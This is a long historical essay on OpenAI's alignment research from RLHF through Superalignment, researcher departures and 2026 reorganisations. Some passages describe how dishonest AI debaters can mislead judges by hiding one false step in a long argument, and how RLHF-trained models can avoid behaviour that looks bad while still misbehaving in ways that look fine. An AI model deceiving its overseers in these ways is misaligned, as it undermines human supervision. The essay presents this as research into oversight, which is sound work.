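OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that it was applying its alignment research to its product for the first time. It had put an early version of the models on the API in January 2021, but had trained that version only on contractors' written answers. The models that became the API's default in January 2022 were trained on the human feedback data, with a slightly different method from the one in the paper. So for at least five years, OpenAI sold nothing based on Christiano's idea.

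### Too good a fit?

In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Jessica Dai called it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research were so well designed for building better products. RLHF seemed to her almost made for that purpose, and she compared it to the focus groups that companies have long used in marketing. She argued that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

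Dai also argued that a company can easily specify values that make a chatbot pleasant to use, such as being helpful, but will find it much harder to specify values that would prevent a catastrophe. She added that human feedback teaches a chatbot to sound good without necessarily changing what it has learned underneath. When she asked ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both named the student Mei and described her as shy, studious and diligent.

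OpenAI's experiments give some support to the complaint that human feedback trains models to sound good. Contractors in 2019 rewarded copying because it looked accurate, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because contractors had rewarded caution. Christiano also accepts part of the complaint, writing that RLHF produces models that avoid behaviour that looks bad but can still behave badly in ways that look fine.

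The coincidence is much weaker evidence about why anyone invented the method. Suppose a laboratory's researchers develop ten techniques because they fear dangerous AI, and one of the techniques also makes chatbots better. The managers put most of their new staff on that one because it can make money. Five years later most of the laboratory's alignment papers are about it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the researchers had been working on products all along.

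OpenAI's record resembles this example. RLHF was the only method its safety researchers proposed in the nonprofit period that had become central to a product by the time Dai wrote.

Learning from human feedback could also have suited products without any commercial motive behind it, because customers and alignment researchers both generally want an AI system that tries to do what its users ask. Christiano said in 2018 that he wanted methods that reduced performance only slightly, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt techniques with a high "alignment tax", meaning a large loss of performance.

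Dai thought most people at OpenAI were genuinely interested in the work, and that an organisation's objectives are distinct from those of its members. Her argument is about how a company's incentives affect a field. It fits the growth of RLHF after 2020 well, but it would be a mistake to extend it back to 2017.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his account in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He was mostly defending RLHF research against people in the safety community who thought it had done harm, but he also explained his original reasons for doing it.

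He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to run into deep difficulties. People can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, such as cost, so they took no interest in the deeper problems. He built RLHF partly to answer that objection and "to facilitate and motivate work on fixes". He first considered using simulated judgments, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

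On this account, RLHF was never supposed to be the solution to alignment. Christiano still warned in 2023 against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and said researchers need to argue that such work addresses important failures.

Critics said RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

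Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was "very confused" by this. In his view, RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT's success was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He doubted that someone else would soon have done the same, because no other company except Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had built its own RLHF system.

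Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for reasons other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and the public had not noticed how much language models had already improved. He believed training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. That example did not persuade Habryka, because Schulman cared about safety too.

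Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on how much investment ChatGPT had added once they compared totals. Habryka had been counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5% to that. But Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

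Their main disagreement was whether RLHF is much better than imitation, and InstructGPT offers a partial test. Contractors preferred the full version to one trained only on written answers 73% of the time. This makes the claim that imitation works "nearly as well" seem too strong, but it does not show how many customers would have noticed or cared. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which had behaved erratically in public. He believed it had been trained without RLHF and called it economically unviable. His evidence for how Microsoft had trained it was another commenter's guess, and someone else replied that Microsoft had probably done the imitation training badly.

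Habryka argued that Christiano had misjudged the effects of his research, but never suggested that he had wanted to help OpenAI make money. He recalled Christiano telling him, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large effect, since otherwise people focused on capabilities would already be working on it, though he warned that he might be misremembering. If his memory is right, Christiano did not expect the commercial value that critics later saw in his work, so it is unlikely to have motivated him. However, the conversations took place after Christiano had left OpenAI, so they are only indirect evidence of what he expected in 2017.

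### How far to trust the account

Christiano was writing about decisions he had made up to six years earlier, for readers who cared about AI risk and were annoyed with him, so he had strong reasons to remember his motives as good. He is also the only source for much of the chronology, including the 2017 trial version and the date when Irving formed his team.

The account is more believable because he admitted that his timetable had been far too optimistic and that the trial version had failed, neither of which helps his case. More importantly, his reasons match what he and his colleagues had said before anyone knew that RLHF would sell, so he did not invent them in 2023. He had explained his fear of competition at length in October 2018, and Ziegler and colleagues linked their work to debate and amplification in a 2019 paper.

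He can speak only for himself, though, and nobody has published a similar account of why OpenAI's managers gave Irving a larger team in 2018 or paid for thousands of hours of contractors' time in 2020. They may have shared his worries, or seen that a language model that follows instructions would be worth more, or both.

By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to train models with human feedback, and either would have been enough. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to customers' prompts over GPT-3's 85% of the time, an improvement that even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted. Safety researchers would have wanted to try the method on a real system whether or not it helped sales. The decision to develop InstructGPT therefore can't show which motive was at work. The same became true of a growing share of OpenAI's alignment research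 after 2020.

Work that was less useful to customers is better evidence of why the research was done. While Lowe's group took RLHF into production and became a separate team, Christiano's began to study tasks that people can judge only with help from AI. In one project the researchers trained a model to summarise whole books, because a person can't easily check such a summary without reading the book. OpenAI might have found a market for book summaries, but the team chose them as a small-scale version of the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. OpenAI published that work in 2021, two years after it took on investors.

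## What happened to OpenAI's safety researchers after 2019?

Seven people from OpenAI contributed to the five main safety papers of its nonprofit period. By the spring of 2021, only John Schulman still worked there. Christiano had left by the time his old team's book summaries came out that year.

| Person | Early safety work | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | Amplification | Left before the paper appeared in October 2018; later co-founded Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit |
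| Geoffrey Irving | Debate, social scientists | Moved to DeepMind by 2020 |
| Dario Amodei | Accident problems, comparisons, debate, amplification | Left in December 2020; co-founded Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Comparisons | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Social scientists | Joined Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | The same four papers as Amodei | Left in January 2021; founded the Alignment Research Center |
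| John Schulman | Accident problems | Stayed until August 2024, then joined Anthropic |

Most of them left about 21 months after the restructuring and six months after OpenAI put its first product on sale.

### Safety research under investors, 2019 and 2020

Until those departures, OpenAI's safety work continued much as before, and some of it was still far from any product. After taking on investors, OpenAI paid for the kind of debates between people that Irving and Askell had proposed in February 2019. Beth Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew less physics than the debaters. Dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words, so the researchers added a kind of cross-examination that made it harder to change a word's meaning partway through a debate.

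In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a problem they could not solve. In a debate about counting primes, the opponent of a false total can always say which half of the range contains a mistake. But a dishonest debater might give an argument with 100 plausible steps, one of them false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a random step, there is a 99% chance that it will be sound. She can't reject all long arguments, because correct ones look the same.

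Arguments like this came up often enough in the experiments to cast doubt on debate, one of OpenAI's own ideas for a safety method. The study also produced nothing OpenAI could sell, so managers who judged safety research by its commercial value would have had little reason to fund it. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that investors had not yet changed which questions the team could ask.

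The range of work also grew. A group including Chris Olah studied how an image-recognition network detects curves, described the network's method in plain English, and used the description to rebuild that part of the network by hand. Others, including the policy researcher Miles Brundage, wrote about how outsiders could check a laboratory's claims about its systems.

The paper counts are harder to interpret. In a database of research on the safety of very powerful AI, Riedel and Deibel found that organisations with a safety focus produced 73 formal technical papers in 2019 but only 50 in 2020. OpenAI published fewer, but so did DeepMind and university groups in Berkeley and Oxford, none of which had just taken on investors. When blog posts are included, the total rose from 125 items to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop in papers, and it discouraged them from comparing individual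 organisations over time.

Their database is also limited for this purpose because it leaves out papers that researchers would probably have written even if they weren't worried about powerful AI. Its compilers therefore had to judge researchers' motives before counting their papers. If OpenAI's researchers had switched to safety work done purely for customers, the database would show a fall in safety research even if the amount of work stayed the same.

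The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts 166 AI articles from OpenAI between 2015 and 2025, 20 of them on safety. Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI's safety publications grew by 75% while its total AI publications fell by 11%. That fits the Charter's plan to publish less but share more safety research. But with so few papers, a handful could account for the 75% rise. A LessWrong post introducing the survey by Delaney and colleagues also calls counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality.

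These figures don't show that the restructuring reduced OpenAI's safety research, but the subject matter changed more clearly. Work on human feedback moved towards customers' tasks, and debate became less prominent after Barnes and Christiano's results.

### Why Amodei left

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" for a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei had told staff he was proud of their work and that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. The announcement gave no reason for his departure. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a reader asked whether anyone knew what the new project was.

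In the same announcement, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, and made safety a key part of her job. It wanted closer "integration of research, product, and safety". Murati promised that OpenAI would also continue some research independently of its immediate product goals. She still led research, product and safety in November 2023, according to the statement in which OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. A safety researcher who found a fault could therefore take it to someone with the power to change the product, but when safety and the product schedule conflicted, that same person was responsible for both.

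Anthropic launched publicly in May 2021 with $124 million from investors. Amodei's co-founders included his sister Daniela, Brown, Olah, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director.

Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote in 2023 that Anthropic's founders had grown concerned that OpenAI was too commercial. Amodei rejected that explanation in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said it was false that they had left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, though he said there had been many questions about how to do it. He also denied that they had objected to selling the technology, and pointed out that he had helped build and commercialise GPT-3. He said that he and his colleagues had their own view of how to develop AI carefully, and that they preferred to try it because arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive.

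Court testimony also describes a struggle over management. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, lawyers asked Sutskever about a memo he had written before the board dismissed Altman. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. His account is not neutral, since much of the memo relied on what Murati had told him, and he and Brockman were on the opposite side of the dispute from Amodei.

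These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Amodei's reported anger in 2019 was about a merger veto that broke a promise and about Altman's denial that the veto existed. He could have been angry about both and still wanted Microsoft's money. He also had a stake in his later statement, because by 2024 Anthropic, which he runs, had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and he could hardly say that large investors corrupt safety research.

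The later actions of the researchers who left to found Anthropic are better evidence of why they left than anyone's statements. They could have founded a charity if they had objected to having investors, but they set up a public benefit corporation and raised venture capital within months. Their objection seems to have been about who was in charge at OpenAI and whether those people could be trusted, and the commercial deal mattered because it had tested that trust. Their departure is also weak evidence that the restructuring drove safety researchers away from commerce, since Anthropic sells Claude, one of ChatGPT's main rivals.

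### Christiano's reasons

Christiano left a month later and gave a different reason. He wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, and that spring he announced the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

Paul Christiano could perhaps have done his theoretical alignment research at OpenAI, which had let him study debates about physics puzzles. But theory needs little computing, so the main advantage of a large laboratory may have mattered less to him. In 2018 he had argued that a project building powerful AI needed people inside it who had made alignment their career, and by leaving he gave up that role. He may have thought others would fill it. Jan Leike, his co-author on the 2017 paper about learning from comparisons, joined OpenAI in January 2021 to lead alignment research.

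In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, the OpenAI board's main link to the AI safety community, left when Open Philanthropy's grant ended. Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, joined the board.

### The Superalignment team

The clearest later test of OpenAI's priorities began on 5 July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI put Sutskever and Leike in charge, gave the team four years, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

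The pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share would shrink as the company acquired more chips. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and set aside 20,000 for the team. If its stock doubled every year, it would have 1.6 million chips by July 2027, and the team's share would have fallen to 1.25%. Even so, 20,000 chips would have been a huge amount for safety research, which had needed very little computing in the nonprofit years.

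The team's best-known result came out that December. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise a system smarter than they are. No such system existed, so they used a weak model to supervise a strong one. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 had copied its teacher, it would have made the same mistakes. With an adjustment that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, though still short of its own best. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of the reward model in RLHF. The researchers concluded that RLHF might not work well on superhuman systems without further research, an unwelcome finding because OpenAI used RLHF in its main product.

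Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) reproduces Leike's first public statement, "I resigned," alongside a long tribute to Sutskever from his colleagues.

Leike explained on X two days later that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic that month.

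Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had helped the world prepare for AGI and learned to release systems safely, but that there was no proven playbook for what came next. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to integrate safety more deeply.

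Neither statement addressed the complaint about computing. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although the team never came close to using 20%. Some also said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI has not published how much computing the team received, so the claim rests on anonymous sources and on Leike, who had a grievance but was also in the best position to know.

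Commercial pressure may explain the shortage, because serving ChatGPT's customers required the same chips. Sutskever's conflict with Altman may also explain it. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then changed his mind, and afterwards hardly took part in running OpenAI. A team led by someone who has just tried to remove the chief executive might struggle for resources even at a charity.

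### What leaving could cost

Public statements by former staff should be read with some caution. That same May, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the terms. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he estimated that his equity was about 85% of his family's wealth.

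Nothing like this could have happened in the nonprofit period, when staff held no equity in OpenAI. It is one of the few effects on safety researchers that can be traced directly to the 2019 structure. It also makes a mild farewell from someone who left between 2019 and 2024 weaker evidence that they were content.

Schulman took over the alignment work after Leike and left for Anthropic three months later. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support. That contradicts Leike, and Schulman was also well placed to judge. He may have been treated better than Leike, or he may have been more polite. His statement is more credible than an earlier one would have been because OpenAI had by then dropped the threat to staff equity.

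### Smaller teams for future systems, larger ones for products

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and that departures had cut this to about 16. Thirty people would have been about 4% of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff in late 2023, a little below the 5 to 7% doing technical safety work in 2017. Lilian Weng led a separate group called safety systems, which worked mainly on making OpenAI's released models safe to use. When she left in November 2024, she wrote that it had more than 80 people.

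The estimates come from different people using different definitions. If they are roughly right, OpenAI employed more people on safety in 2024 than it had staff of any kind in July 2017, and most of the safety staff worked on products. We would expect a company to assign them that way if safety served its customers. But a charity running a chatbot with 100 million weekly users would also have needed many people to keep it from giving dangerous advice.

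OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its teams working on more distant or severe dangers. Miles Brundage, who led its AGI readiness team, resigned in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI disbanded the team. The Obsolete newsletter article *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* treats this as part of a shift away from OpenAI's original safety mission.

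OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks. In July 2024, days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety, OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later gave up the role. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that OpenAI did not announce either change publicly. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams dissolved in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and, shortly before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Preparedness.

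When OpenAI dissolved a team, it often moved the people into other groups, so the work could continue. But the work lost a manager whose only job was to argue for it when chips and staff were scarce. Leike's complaint suggests that his team needed such a manager, and that it didn't get enough resources even when it had two.

### The 2026 merger and Christiano's return

In July 2026 OpenAI combined its safety and research teams. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of safety systems, left in the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under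 a research leader.

One argument for the merger comes from OpenAI's first safety researchers. Amodei and Christiano both wanted safety people to work beside those building the most advanced systems, and a shared manager brings the two groups closer. Glaese also has safety experience, having led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback to follow rules. The risk is that an executive responsible for research progress also has to decide when safety should slow it down. OpenAI had created a similar conflict in 2020 by putting Murati in charge of both safety and products.

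News of the merger came out before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was not reorganising in response to the outcry. Its next major safety appointment came during the outcry, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September.

On a favourable reading, OpenAI chose one of the people least likely to flatter it. Christiano invented the method that shapes how ChatGPT behaves, then spent years warning that it would not be enough. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He then worked on AI safety for the US government. Because he is not a director of the company, he has no duty to its shareholders.

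The *OpenAI Report Card* interprets the appointment as public relations. The appointment came little more than a month after the Hugging Face attack made headlines, and OpenAI had to add a separate director by late October anyway. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board and can outvote him.

Both readings can be true. A company that wants to repair its reputation gains most from appointing someone whose judgment critics respect, and such a person is also the most likely to object in public or resign. Either would hurt OpenAI, which gives him more influence than one vote in 11 would suggest. Nobody outside the board can yet say whether he has used that influence.

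Six days after the appointment, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing three months earlier. The listing is compatible with that view, but future shareholders will have a financial interest in how he applies it.

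### Everything else that changed

The restructuring was only one of several large changes at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, so comparing the two years is not enough to attribute the difference to investors.

| | March 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | GPT-2, which could write a convincing page | GPT-4, which could pass professional exams |
| Staff | About 100 | About 770 |
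| Products | None | API and ChatGPT |
| Other employers for alignment researchers | Mainly DeepMind and a few nonprofits and universities | Also Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center |
| Public attention to AI risk | Mostly specialists | Government summits and congressional hearings |

Each of these could have changed safety research on its own. In 2018 no model could hold a conversation, so researchers tested their ideas on digits and puzzles. Once models could follow instructions, researchers at a charity would also have wanted to test their methods on them, and their work would have looked more like product development. An organisation of 770 people needs departments and vice-presidents, and it will reorganise them. After ChatGPT, journalists covered resignations that would have gone unreported in 2018, which makes the later years look more turbulent.

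Riedel and Deibel's figures allow a rough comparison with laboratories that did not restructure. If the 2020 decline at DeepMind and the universities shows what would have happened to OpenAI anyway, the restructuring had no visible effect on its number of papers that year. This is a weak test, because the figures cover only the first two years and don't show whether the papers' topics changed. The comparison is harder still by the time of Superalignment, because DeepMind was racing to catch up with ChatGPT and so was itself affected by OpenAI's commercial success.

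Even the departures of 2020 have more than one possible cause. GPT-3 came out that May, seven months before Amodei left, and showed investors that making language models much larger made them much better. His group would have found it far harder to raise $124 million for a rival laboratory a year earlier, however unhappy they were with Altman or Microsoft.
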